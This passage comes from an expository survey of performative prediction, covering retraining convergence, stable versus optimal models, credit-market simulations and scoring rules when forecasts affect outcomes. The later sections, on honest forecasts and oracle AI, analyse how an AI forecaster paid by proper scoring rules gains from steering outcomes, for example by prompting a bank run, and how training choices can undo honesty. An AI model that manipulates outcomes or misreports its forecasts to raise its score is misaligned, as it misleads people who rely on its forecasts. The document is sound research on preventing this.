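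The sequence never reaches 0.25. In practice, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, one stops when the updates fall below some threshold. The remaining distance to the stable model then depends on the ratio. With a ratio of 0.2, it is at most a quarter of the last update. With a ratio of 0.9, it could be nine times the last update, so a small update is weak evidence that the model is nearly stable.

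The theorem also covers self-defeating predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of a service that predicts trip times. Suppose that a trip takes 20 minutes in dry weather and would take 26 in rain if the forecast stayed at 20, but that each minute added to the forecast keeps enough drivers at home to shorten the trip by a fifth of a minute. A forecast of 26 minutes then produces a trip of 24.8. Forecasting 24.8 produces a trip of 25.04, and forecasting 25.04 produces one of 24.992. The forecasts alternate above and below 25 as they approach it, and a forecast of 25 comes exactly true. Because that forecast has no error, the stable model is also optimal in this example.

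The theorem does not cover the newspaper that forecasts a bank run. For squared loss, it requires each extra point in the announcement to add less than one point to the probability of a run, but near 60 per cent each extra point adds about 1.2. If the newspaper kept announcing the probability that its last announcement had produced, its forecasts would still settle, but the final forecast would depend on the first. Starting from 30 per cent, the forecasts would drift down to 10, and starting from 70 per cent, they would drift up to 90. Uniqueness is therefore an important part of the theorem, because without it two forecasters who both retrain faithfully can end up with very different stable forecasts.

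Sometimes there is no need to wait for convergence. Hardt studies outcomes whose average is a fixed signal plus a constant multiple of the prediction, as the coin's is, and shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to find the multiple. In the table, $\theta$ first rises by 0.2 and then by 0.04, so the multiple $\varepsilon$ is $0.04/0.2 = 0.2$, and the stable model is $0.2/(1 - 0.2) = 0.25$. This works only if the response has this form and stays the same between rounds. It also somewhat weakens the argument from checkability, because a forecaster who has learned $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ can compute the optimal model, 0.333, just as easily.

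### Gradient steps and finite samples

Exact refitting is an idealization. Large models learn by *gradient descent*, in which each update moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. *Repeated gradient descent* takes one such step on the data from the current model, deploys the result, and does it again:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_k)}\,[\nabla \ell(z; \theta_k)],$$

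where $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient treats the data as fixed, so this too requires no knowledge of the distribution map.

Each gradient step is computed on data that the step itself will change, but the method can still work. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why with an argument by Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, which compares the method to gradient descent on the fixed data that the stable model would produce. At distance $d$ from the stable model, the gradient on the fixed data has length at least $\gamma d$, and the gradient on the current data differs from it by at most $\varepsilon\beta d$. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, this difference is smaller than the gradient on the fixed data, so the two gradients point less than 90 degrees apart and a short enough step still makes progress. The difference also shrinks to zero as the model approaches stability.

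In the coin example, the slope is $2(\theta - 0.25)$ on the stable model's data and $1.6(\theta - 0.25)$ on the current data. The feedback makes the slope shallower but doesn't change its sign, so the forecaster still moves toward 0.25. With a step size of 0.25, it moves from 0 to 0.1, 0.16 and 0.196, which is slower than refitting exactly.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated gradient descent converges only under a stricter limit on $\varepsilon$, which approaches $\gamma/(\beta + \gamma)$ as the steps get smaller. They left open whether gradient descent needs a stricter limit than $\gamma/\beta$. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that, with a suitable step size, it converges whenever $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, provided that the stable model is not at the edge of the allowed range.

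A bank also sees a finite number of loans, not the whole distribution. For this case, Perdomo and colleagues showed that if $\varepsilon < \gamma/(2\beta)$ and each round uses enough data, retraining comes within any chosen distance $\delta$ of the stable model and with high probability stays there. The data needed per round grows as $1/(\varepsilon\delta)^m$, where $m$ is the number of features plus one for the outcome. With ten features, halving $\delta$ multiplies the requirement by $2^{11} = 2048$. The requirement grows this fast because their proof requires the sample to be close to the whole distribution in earth mover's distance, which takes much more data than estimating the average gradient accurately.

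### Deploying after every update or rarely

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed this dependence on the number of features by analysing *stochastic gradient descent*, which updates the parameters after each case. In performative prediction, the learner must also choose when to deploy the updated model, because only deployment changes the data. Under *greedy deploy*, the bank deploys the updated model after every loan. Under *lazy deploy*, it makes many updates on data from one deployed model before it deploys the next.

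Greedy deploy converges at the rate that stochastic gradient descent has on data that do not respond. After $k$ cases, the expected squared distance from the stable model is at most

$$\frac{M}{(\gamma - \varepsilon\beta)^2 k + 8L^2},$$

where $L$ and $M$ are constants that depend on how noisy the gradients are and, in the case of $M$, on how far away the first model was. The difference is that $\gamma - \varepsilon\beta$ has replaced the curvature $\gamma$. In the coin example this is $2 - 0.4 = 1.6$, the weakened pull from before. As $\varepsilon$ approaches $\gamma/\beta$ the number goes to zero, and each halving of it roughly quadruples the number of cases that the bound requires.

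Lazy deploy approximates repeated risk minimization. The bank collects about $k^\alpha$ cases after the $k$-th deployment, for some $\alpha > 0$ of its choice, so each model is closer to an exact fit than the last. The table gives how many deployments and cases are enough for an expected squared distance of $\delta$. The entries for lazy deploy are limits that the true exponents approach when the bank collects many cases from the start. The last two columns set $\delta = 0.0001$ and ignore constant factors, so they show only the pattern.

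| Scheme | Deployments | Cases | Deployments at $\delta = 0.0001$ | Cases at $\delta = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $1/\delta$ | $1/\delta$ | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, $\alpha = 1$ | $1/\delta$ | $1/\delta^{2}$ | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Lazy, $\alpha = 2$ | $1/\delta^{1/2}$ | $1/\delta^{3/2}$ | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Lazy, $\alpha = 4$ | $1/\delta^{1/4}$ | $1/\delta^{5/4}$ | 10 | 100,000 |

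On these bounds, lazy deploy needs fewer deployments than greedy deploy only when $\alpha$ is above 1, and it always uses more data. The figure of ten deployments in the last row is optimistic if the feedback is strong, because the full bound has another term, which is multiplied by roughly $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)^2$ at each deployment. With $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma = 0.9$, about an eighth of the initial squared distance would remain after ten deployments.

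Deploying fewer models can easily be worth the extra data. Each new model takes engineering work, and the people it affects have to adapt to it. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. The paper's algorithm finds a random mixture of models that is stable on average. Under conditions like those of the convergence theorem, the average of the mixture is a single stable model. The number of deployments is roughly proportional to $d\log(1/\delta)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\delta$ is now how much refitting could still reduce the loss. Unlike the earlier guarantees, this bound does not get worse as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\gamma/\beta$.

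Since bounds can be loose, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also compared greedy and lazy deploy in a simulation where the learner estimates an average that shifts with the published estimate. Greedy deploy did better when the feedback was weak, and lazy deploy did better when it was strong. Among lazy schedules, short intervals made faster progress early on, but long intervals did better in the end. Both schemes assume that only the model changes the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends them to data that also drift for outside reasons, where the guarantees depend on how much the stable model changes over time.

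### A simulated credit market

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank. They used ten features for each of 18,357 people from a public Kaggle credit-scoring dataset, chosen so that about 45 per cent had defaulted. The bank fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a penalty on large coefficients that makes the loss strongly convex.

The applicants could change three features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they had. Each applicant wanted a low predicted risk, but changing features was costly, and the cost grew with the square of the change. An applicant with features $x$, facing a model with coefficients $\theta$, chose new features $x'$ to maximize

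$$-\theta^{\top}x' - \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\lVert x' - x \rVert^2.$$

The solution is $x' = x - \varepsilon\theta$ for the three changeable features, so an applicant lowers those that raise the score and raises those that lower it, each by an amount proportional to the size of its coefficient. This makes the distribution map ε-sensitive with the same $\varepsilon$, so the experimenters could set the strength of the feedback directly.

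Of the values of $\varepsilon$ reported, only the smallest, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, met the theorem's condition. The features were scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, so at that value a coefficient of 1 leads an applicant to move a feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Repeated risk minimization converged in a few rounds when $\varepsilon$ was small and diverged when it was large. Repeated gradient descent did the same more slowly, and it converged for small values even though none of them met the limit in its own theorem. In a smaller version with two features, a large $\varepsilon$ made the models oscillate.

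Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran the same simulator with the bank seeing one applicant at a time. The cutoff $\gamma/\beta$ was about 0.011. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, greedy deploy did better. At $\varepsilon = 100$, nearly 9,000 times the cutoff, lazy deploy did far better, and it improved as the intervals between deployments grew. They had no theory to guide the step sizes at that strength, so they set part of the schedule by trial and error. Still, retraining can evidently converge well beyond the range the theorem covers. The theorem has to hold for the worst distribution map of a given sensitivity, and the simulator's map is mild, since it shifts everyone's features by the same amount.

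These experiments used real people's features and defaults but simulated how applicants respond to the bank's model. Every simulated applicant knew the model's coefficients, responded to them perfectly, and repaid or defaulted just as before, so the simulation leaves out the effect of interest rates on default. The experiments are good evidence that retraining behaves as the mathematics predicts when people respond by a smooth formula, but they don't measure how strongly real borrowers respond.

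Real responses may not be smooth. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when a lender or a doctor acts only on scores above a cutoff, a tiny change in the model can change the decision, and the distribution map can jump. Farina and Perdomo, who also seek stable models, call the assumption of weak and smooth influence "patently false in practice".

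## The case for minimizing loss after deployment

Even if retraining settles on a stable model, the bank's future losses still depend on the model it uses to price loans, because a different model would lead to different defaults. According to the argument for optimality, a bank that wants low losses should choose the model with the lowest performative risk, even if another model fits the resulting records better. Kehrenberg and colleagues think deployers usually want the lowest performative risk, and they present the search for a stable model mainly as a practical substitute.

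In the coin example with $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, the forecaster who ignores the feedback has a performative risk of 0.194, against 0.1875 for the stable forecaster and 0.1833 for the optimal one. Retraining therefore closes about 61 per cent of the first forecaster's gap to the optimum. The rest remains however long the forecaster keeps retraining, because a more extreme forecast has a higher loss on the tosses that the stable forecasts produced.

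Retraining removes a smaller share of the avoidable loss when the feedback is stronger. The avoidable loss is the loss above the optimum, and it is proportional to the square of the distance from $\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}$. Since $\mu$ is $2(1 - \varepsilon)$ times as far from $\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}$ as the stable value is, retraining leaves $1/(4(1-\varepsilon)^2)$ of the avoidable loss. That share is about a quarter when the feedback is very weak, 39 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 69 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

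### The echo chamber

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, base their case for optimality on a comparison between stable models and echo chambers. People in an echo chamber feel surer of their ideas each time they voice them, but nobody there tests whether the ideas are reasonable. A bank with a stable model is in a similar position, because it tests the model only on data that the model helped to produce.

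For example, suppose that 5 per cent of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no defaults and charged its lowest rate. Each point that the bank adds to the predicted risk raises the interest rate, which raises the default rate by 0.75 points. If the bank predicts that 20 per cent will default, then 20 per cent do, and refitting the model to the new data returns 20 per cent again. But three quarters of those defaults happen because of the forecast. The expected squared error is 0.16, and it would have been 0.05 if the bank had predicted no defaults.

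A lower loss can be worse for the borrowers. If 20 per cent of a group would default at the lowest interest rate, and the feedback were the same, the bank would minimize squared error by predicting certain default, and 95 per cent would then default.

Miller and colleagues also describe a case in which every model is stable. For example, a contractor's jobs might take, on average, as long as the contractor estimates, with a standard deviation equal to that average. Estimates of ten days and two days would both be right on average, but their expected squared errors would be 100 and 4. Retraining returns whichever estimate the contractor began with, so stability gives no reason to prefer one to another. Their real-world parallel is a student who hears a prediction of a poor exam result, stops studying and does badly.

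Retraining also ignores anything the bank cares about that depends only on the data. Suppose the bank wants fewer defaults as well as accurate predictions, and adds a penalty for each default to its loss. When it refits, its records contain the same number of defaults whichever model it considers, so the penalty adds the same amount to every model's loss. Miller and colleagues point out that the stable models are therefore the same with or without the penalty. The penalty has an effect only if the bank compares the default rates that different models would produce.

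### How far apart the two models can be

Supporters of retraining can reply that the stable model is often close to the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that

$$\lVert \theta_{\mathrm{PO}} - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}} \rVert \le \frac{2L\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

for every stable model and every optimal one. As before, $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the distribution map and $\gamma$ is the curvature of the loss. The new constant $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data, so that moving a case by one unit changes the loss on it by at most $L$. The bound does not need the condition $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, though without it there may be no stable model to compare.

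The proof is short. Let $d$ be the distance between the two models.

1. On the stable model's data, the stable model has the lowest loss. By strong convexity, the optimal model's loss on those data is higher by at least $\gamma d^2/2$.
2. On its own data, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's loss on its own data. The optimal model's loss must therefore differ by at least $\gamma d^2/2$ between the two sets of data.
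3. The two sets of data are at most $\varepsilon d$ apart, so the optimal model's loss can differ by at most $L\varepsilon d$ between them.

Putting these together gives $\gamma d^2/2 \le L\varepsilon d$, which is the bound.

If the feedback is weak enough, a bank that retrains ends up near the optimum without searching for it. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) adds that a nearby stable model can be a good starting point for a local search for the optimal one. Kehrenberg and colleagues give a version of the bound for data with memory, where this round's data depend partly on the last round's. Their version divides the bound by $1 - \varepsilon$, which makes it a quarter larger at $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

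The bound's weakness is that it depends on $L$. Squared loss changes faster as the error grows, so $L$ is finite only if outcomes and predictions stay within some range, and a wider range makes $L$ larger. In the coin example, forecasts stay between 0 and 100 per cent if $\theta$ is at most 0.5. Then $L = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, and the bound is 0.2, while the true distance is 0.083. Perdomo and colleagues also give a corresponding bound on the difference in loss. It is 0.44 here, although no forecast in the range has a performative risk above 0.25.

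### When retraining settles on the worst model

Miller and colleagues constructed a case in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. In one version, the loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2 - y\theta$, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, and deploying $\theta$ produces the outcome $y = 0.6\theta$.

For positive $\theta$, the loss can describe a shop that gives a product shelf space $\theta$. The space costs $\tfrac12\theta^2$, and the product earns $y\theta$, where $y$ is demand. The loss is cost minus earnings, so a negative loss is a profit. Demand depends on shelf space because customers forget products they do not see. If the shop takes demand as given, its best choice is $\theta = y$. The table shows the results when the shop starts at $\theta = 1$ and repeatedly refits to the latest demand.

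| Round | Shelf space $\theta$ | Demand $y$ | Actual loss | Loss the shop expects after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.18 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.036 | −0.065 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.216 | −0.013 | −0.023 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.130 | −0.005 | −0.008 |

Each refit looks like an improvement on the current data, and each one leaves the shop worse off. Shelf space shrinks toward zero, which is the only stable choice. Here $\gamma = \beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.6$, so the convergence theorem applies and retraining works exactly as it should. But the performative risk is

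$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \tfrac12\theta^2 - 0.6\theta^2 = -0.1\theta^2,$$

which is highest at zero. The shop began at an optimal choice and would have done best never to retrain.

The distance bound is true here but useless. The loss changes with $y$ at a rate of at most 1, so $L = 1$ and the bound is 1.2, but every allowed model is already within 1 of zero. The difference in loss between the stable choice and the best one can also be arbitrarily large. If $\theta$ could range from $-10$ to 10, the difference would be 10.

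### Why convergence does not guarantee a low loss

The shop goes wrong because it counts only half of the feedback. When it refits, it treats $y$ as fixed, so it calculates the slope of its loss in $\theta$ as $\theta - y$, which is $0.4\theta$ when $y = 0.6\theta$. This is positive for positive $\theta$, so the shop concludes that it should cut shelf space. But extra shelf space also raises demand, which increases earnings on all the space the product already has. This adds $-0.6\theta$ to the slope, so the true slope is $-0.2\theta$ and the shop should add space.

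More generally, raising $\theta$ by one unit increases the slope of the loss on fixed data by at least $\gamma$, and the resulting change in the data can reduce this increase by up to $\varepsilon\beta$. Retraining converges if $\gamma > \varepsilon\beta$. The performative risk also includes the effect of the changing data on the loss, which can reduce the increase by another $\varepsilon\beta$, so the performative risk is certain to curve upward only if $\gamma > 2\varepsilon\beta$. When $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$, retraining is certain to converge, but the performative risk may curve downward and be highest where retraining stops.

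With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the shop's performative risk would be $0.1\theta^2$, and zero would be the best choice. Retraining converges smoothly to zero at both strengths, so the shop can't tell from the convergence whether zero is the best choice or the worst. The borrowers with a 20 per cent default rate are also in the middle range, since $\gamma = \beta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.75$.

Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex when the sensitivity is below $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and the distribution map satisfies *mixture dominance*. Under this condition, if a deployed model is a weighted average of two others, any fixed model's loss on the resulting data is no higher than the same weighted average of its losses on the data from the other two. A convex risk makes the optimum much easier to find, but the stable model can still be suboptimal, as the coin example shows.

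Even when the performative risk is convex, the stable forecast can be much worse than the best one. In another of their examples, the outcome has a fixed average, but its standard deviation is proportional to the forecast. Suppose the average is 10 and the standard deviation is twice the forecast. Refitting returns 10 after one round from any starting forecast, and the expected squared error is then $20^2 = 400$. A forecast of 2 is 8 below the average, but it reduces the standard deviation to 4, so the expected squared error is $64 + 16 = 80$. The performative risk in this example is convex however strong the feedback is, and the stable forecast is always 10.

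### Comparisons in simulation

Miller and colleagues also compared the two approaches in simulations, running each algorithm 50 times. They used greedy and lazy deploy to seek stability, and two other methods to seek optimality. The *two-stage* method estimates how the data respond to the model, then minimizes the estimated performative risk. The *derivative-free* method tries slightly altered models and compares their losses.

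In the first simulation, a regression model's parameters shift the outcomes it predicts, a simplified version of an election forecast that affects turnout. When this effect was weak ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), greedy and lazy deploy came close to the lowest performative risk. When it was strong ($\varepsilon = 100$), they made no progress, and the other two methods did much better. The result at $\varepsilon = 100$ is weak evidence about how far a stable model's performative risk is above the minimum, because the retraining methods never reached a stable model there.

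The second simulation used the credit market from the previous section. With weak feedback ($\varepsilon = 0.0001$), the two methods that aim at the optimum, two-stage and derivative-free, were significantly more accurate than greedy and lazy deploy. The two-stage method needed only a few thousand samples, but the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. With strong feedback ($\varepsilon = 100$), the two-stage method was only slightly less accurate than before, the derivative-free method failed despite extensive tuning, and greedy and lazy deploy hardly improved after about 10,000 samples.

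When the feedback strength $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the stable and optimal models should have almost the same loss. A coefficient of 1 then leads an applicant to move a feature by only a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation, so every model faces nearly the same data. Miller and colleagues take their result at this strength as evidence that stable models do significantly worse even when feedback is weak, but the difference in accuracy more likely comes from how well each algorithm had fitted the model.

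A later comparison is less favourable to methods that aim at the optimum. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) simulates bankruptcy prediction with records of Taiwanese companies, using all 220 bankrupt companies and 220 solvent ones. Companies adjust 85 of their 95 features in response to the model, and some that would have gone bankrupt become solvent. The table gives the average accuracy of five methods, the first four of which use logistic regression, under the weakest and strongest feedback tested.

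| Method | Aims at | Weakest feedback | Strongest feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated risk minimization | Stability | 78.3% | 73.0% |
| Repeated gradient descent | Stability | 79.7% | 74.4% |
| Two-stage | Optimality | 71.3% | 68.6% |
| PerfGD (gradient descent that includes the effect on the data) | Optimality | 80.4% | 73.5% |
| Derivative-free | Optimality | 53.6% | 54.6% |

PerfGD did about as well as retraining, and the other two methods that aim at the optimum did worse. Zhong and colleagues explain that changes in companies' solvency make the performative risk jump, so methods that follow its slope can miss the optimum. Their own method, which seeks a stable model, reached 87.7 and 81.3 per cent. Its lead is weak evidence for seeking stability, because the method can draw curved boundaries between bankrupt and solvent companies and logistic regression cannot.

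No stable model can have a lower performative risk than an optimal model of the same type, so these results are evidence against the methods for finding the optimum, but not against the goal of finding it. The results also all come from simulated responses. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that real-world experiments are rare because an organization sees only the data that its deployed model produces, and borrowers may take years to change their finances and reapply.

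## The case for honest forecasts

Depositors who act on a newspaper's forecast of a bank run care less about the forecast's loss than about whether the announced probability is still accurate after they have read it. Oesterheld and colleagues adopt honesty as their standard for practical reasons like this. If the probability of an event after an announcement can be far from the announced probability, nobody can draw a useful conclusion from the announcement.

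They treat honesty as a problem of incentives. Someone asks an expert, who may be a person or an AI system, for probabilities and pays according to a scoring rule. The expert knows the function $f$ that maps each report to the resulting outcome distribution, but the person paying does not. They ask whether any scoring rule makes it best for the expert to report a fixed point, $f(p) = p$. Part of their interest comes from *oracle AI*, a proposed safety design in which a capable system only makes forecasts and does not pursue goals of its own. Such a system would still affect the world if people acted on its forecasts.

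### Scores that reward honesty

Suppose first that the report has no effect on the outcome. The expert assigns a probability $p_j$ to each possible outcome $j$, and outcome $i$ then occurs. Two standard scores are

$$\text{logarithmic: } \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{quadratic: } 2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2.$$

An expert who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance and reports that figure expects a quadratic score of 0.58 and a logarithmic score of −0.611. Reporting 80 per cent would lower these to 0.56 and −0.639. Both rules are strictly proper, so any report that differs from the expert's belief lowers the expected score. With two outcomes, the quadratic score is 1 minus twice the squared loss of the earlier sections, so the report that maximises the expected quadratic score also minimises the expected squared loss.

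Strictly proper rules also give higher scores, on average, for events that are easy to predict. An honest expert expects a quadratic score of 0.5 for a fair coin and 0.82 for an event with a 90 per cent chance. This does no harm if the expert cannot influence the event, but an expert whose report does influence it can score higher by making the event easier to predict.

The coin with $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ shows the trade. When $X = +1$, $f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p$, and the expected squared loss is the squared error of the report plus the variance of the coin:

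$$(p - f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1 - f(p)).$$

The stable forecaster's honest 75 per cent has a loss of $0 + 0.1875$, and the optimal forecaster's 83.3 per cent has a loss of $0.0044 + 0.1789$. The error in the optimal forecast adds 0.0044 to the loss, but the more lopsided coin reduces it by 0.0086.

### Why the best report is almost never honest

Changing the scoring rule changes the size of the error, but rarely removes it. For a yes-or-no event, let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an expert who honestly reports $p$, and let $g(p)$ be the slope of $G$. Every differentiable proper rule gives an expert who reports $p$, when the true probability is $q$, an expected score of

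$$G(p) + g(p)\,(q - p).$$

Now put $q = f(p)$, because the true probability depends on the report, and set the derivative in $p$ to zero. The result is

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{g(p)}{g'(p)}.$$

The left side is the error of the best report, if that report lies strictly between 0 and 100 per cent. The factor $f'(p)$ measures how strongly the outcome responds to the report. In the fraction, $g$ is the expert's gain per unit increase in the true probability, and $g'$ determines the penalty for being wrong. The table applies the formula to the coin. The last row uses $G(p) = e^{Kp}/K$, where the payer chooses the constant $K$, here 20.

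| Scoring rule | $g(p)/g'(p)$ | Best report | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | $p - \tfrac12$ | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Logarithmic | $p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 80.6% | 76.1% |
| Exponential, $K = 20$ | $1/K$ | 76.3% | 75.3% |

An honest report can be the best one only if the right side of the formula is zero. Under the quadratic score, that requires either a fixed point at exactly 50 per cent or an outcome whose probability doesn't respond to small changes in the report around the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any number of outcomes and any twice-differentiable, strictly proper rule. If one draws $f$ at random from a suitably smooth family of functions, with probability 1 no report is both honest and best-scoring. Their theorem excludes reports that give some outcome a probability of zero, and such a report can be both honest and best-scoring.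 For example, if a run always follows an announcement that a run is certain, the announcement is honest and gets the highest possible score.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already found that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts. Chan also constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in a model with audits.

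How large can the error be? Suppose that one unit of change in the report moves the outcome distribution by at most $L_f$, measuring both as straight-line distances between lists of probabilities. Let $L_G$ be the steepest slope of $G$ and $\gamma$ its smallest curvature. Then the best report satisfies

$$\lVert p - f(p) \rVert \le \frac{L_f L_G}{\gamma}.$$

For a yes-or-no event and the quadratic score, this means the announced probability is off by at most $L_f/2$. If the influence is 0.2, the limit is 10 percentage points, and the coin forecaster is off by 6.7. The logarithmic score has a tighter limit of about $0.22L_f$, or 4.5 points, and the coin forecaster's error under that score comes very close to it.

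The error can be much larger when the influence is stronger. If a report of $p$ makes the event's probability $0.3 + 0.5p$, the only honest report is 60 per cent. The report with the best quadratic score is 100 per cent, although the event then happens only 80 per cent of the time. Above a slope of 0.5, the largest possible error shrinks, because the probability follows the report so closely that most reports are nearly accurate.

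But an expert whose forecast is nearly accurate may still have steered the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a function with a single fixed point at 80 per cent, which is the only honest forecast, and a slope of 0.97 below it. Announcing zero gives the event a probability of 2.4 per cent, so the forecast is off by only 2.4 points. Zero is also the best-scoring report, with an expected squared loss of 0.024 against 0.16 for the honest forecast, although it is 80 points away from the honest one. They show that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, the distance between the best-scoring report and the fixed point can be arbitrarily close to the largest possible distance, even with $L_f$ below 1.

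### Paying for accuracy with exponential stakes

For yes-or-no events, the payer can make the error as small as desired by using the exponential $g$ in the table and raising $K$. With this $g$, $g/g'$ is $1/K$ for every report, so the error is at most $L_f/K$. The payer has to know a limit on the expert's influence but doesn't need to know $f$.

The drawback of this rule is that the penalty for a given misreport is proportional to $e^{Kq}$, where $q$ is the true probability, so the stakes vary widely. At $K = 20$, the penalty for an error of five points is about 22,000 times as large when the true probability is 75 per cent as when it is 25 per cent. The paper gives the example of a human expert who could earn millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. An AI system trained on such a score might learn to forecast badly where the stakes are low.

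Oesterheld and colleagues show that no proper scoring rule can avoid this. If a proper rule keeps the error below some small $\epsilon$ for all feedback within the limit $L_f$, the ratio between its stakes at different probabilities must grow exponentially in $1/\epsilon$. The ratio is large even among probabilities between a quarter and three quarters. A penalty on extreme reports would also reduce the error bound, but the rule would no longer be proper, and the expert would misreport their beliefs even about events that nobody can influence.

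With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. With three, the possible reports form a triangle, and $G$, the honest expert's expected score, can be treated as the height of the ground at each point. If the true distribution moves uphill whenever the expert shifts the report sideways, along a contour line, the expert gains from the uphill movement and loses from the sideways error. The penalty is small because the slope barely changes direction along a short stretch of a gently curving contour, and every strictly proper rule has such a contour somewhere in the middle of the triangle. Making the ground steeper doesn't help, since it multiplies the gain and the penalty alike. With two outcomes, the reports lie on a line, so the expert can't shift the report sideways.

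The unavoidable error in this construction is small, though. When the influence $L_f$ is weak, the error is about $0.013 L_f$, or about 0.0025 for an influence of 0.2. The theorem rules out perfect honesty, but some rule might still get close enough for practical use.

The same team simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes under an ordinary rule, the quadratic score. In each run they drew a random distribution for each of the five reports that declare one outcome certain, and every other report produced the corresponding mixture of these distributions. They started 1,000 runs and stopped 52 that had not finished within two minutes. In the other 948, the distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting distribution averaged 0.100, equivalent to overstating one outcome's probability by about 7 percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. The middle half of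 the distances ran from 0.042 to 0.138.

The errors were correlated with how strongly the outcome responded to the forecast (0.31) and with how lopsided the honest forecast was (0.41). Both correlations fit the formula for yes-or-no events, in which the error is the product of the two. Because the simulation used random linear functions, its average error of 0.100 isn't an estimate of errors in banking or elections. It is some evidence, though, that large errors don't require a contrived example.

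### Which honest forecast?

In the bank-run example, announcements of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all honest. Under the quadratic score they earn 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82. The expert will therefore avoid announcing 60 per cent, but because the other two scores are equal, has no reason to prefer a bank that will probably survive to one that will probably fail.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. An expert rewarded by a strictly proper scoring rule never maximizes their expected score with an honest forecast that is a mixture of other honest forecasts. For yes-or-no events, the best honest forecast is therefore always the lowest or the highest one. The scoring rule alone determines which, so a rule chosen to reward accuracy can also determine whether the depositors keep their money, without anyone noticing.

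If the expert doesn't have to be honest, the problem gets worse, because the report with the highest expected quadratic score is that a run is certain. A run then follows with probability 94.6 per cent, and the expected score is 0.892. The best low forecast is about 3 per cent, which leads to a run with probability 8.2 per cent and has an expected score of 0.844. A newspaper that paid the expert for accuracy would therefore give the expert a reason to cause a run.

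An exponential rule would let the newspaper favour one outcome, because the score for an honest forecast rises with the probability of whichever outcome the newspaper puts in the formula. With $K$ large enough, a rule based on the probability of *no* run steers the expert toward an announcement near 10 per cent. But someone then has to decide in advance which outcome is good, which is easy for a bank run and much harder for a forecast of, say, migration or house prices.

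Repeated retraining involves no such judgment, and the fixed point it reaches depends on where it starts. Oesterheld and colleagues count this as a safety advantage because the process doesn't search for the fixed point that is easiest to predict. But a high first forecast could lead to a bad outcome for depositors. A newspaper could reduce this risk by starting with a low forecast, or by using such a system only where there is a single, tolerable fixed point.

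### Optimizing as if the outcome were fixed

Another repair is to delete the term $f'(p)\,g(p)$, the expert's reward for moving the outcome, which produces the right side of the formula for the best report. The remaining condition is $g'(p)\,(f(p) - p) = 0$, and when $g'$ is positive, its only solutions are honest reports. Programmers call this a *stop-gradient*, because the computer treats the outcome distribution as a constant when it calculates the slope of the score. Ordinary training on observed outcomes, such as repeated gradient descent, already works this way, which is why it leads the coin forecaster to the honest 75 per cent.

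Prediction markets can also produce this result. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market in which each trader has little influence on the price, and show that the equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point. Such a trader can barely affect the outcome, and so has little to gain except by forecasting it accurately.

The stop-gradient's effect is easy to lose by accident, because it depends on every part of the training process treating outcomes as given. A developer who trains the system by trial and error, trying whole forecasts and keeping those that scored well, gets the optimal forecast instead of the honest one. Selecting among trained forecasters can have the same effect. Suppose a company trains many forecasters honestly, each with different settings, and keeps the settings with the best record. If one of them settles at 83.3 per cent on the coin, its loss of 0.1833 is lower than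 the honest forecaster's 0.1875, and the company selects it.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes two more ways a forecaster may come to take its own influence into account. It may search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Or it may learn only from historical records, where it had no influence, and then generalize to a setting where it knows people will respond. In both cases, the forecaster may not be honest even if the training rule is exactly right.

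### Forecasting a world without the forecast

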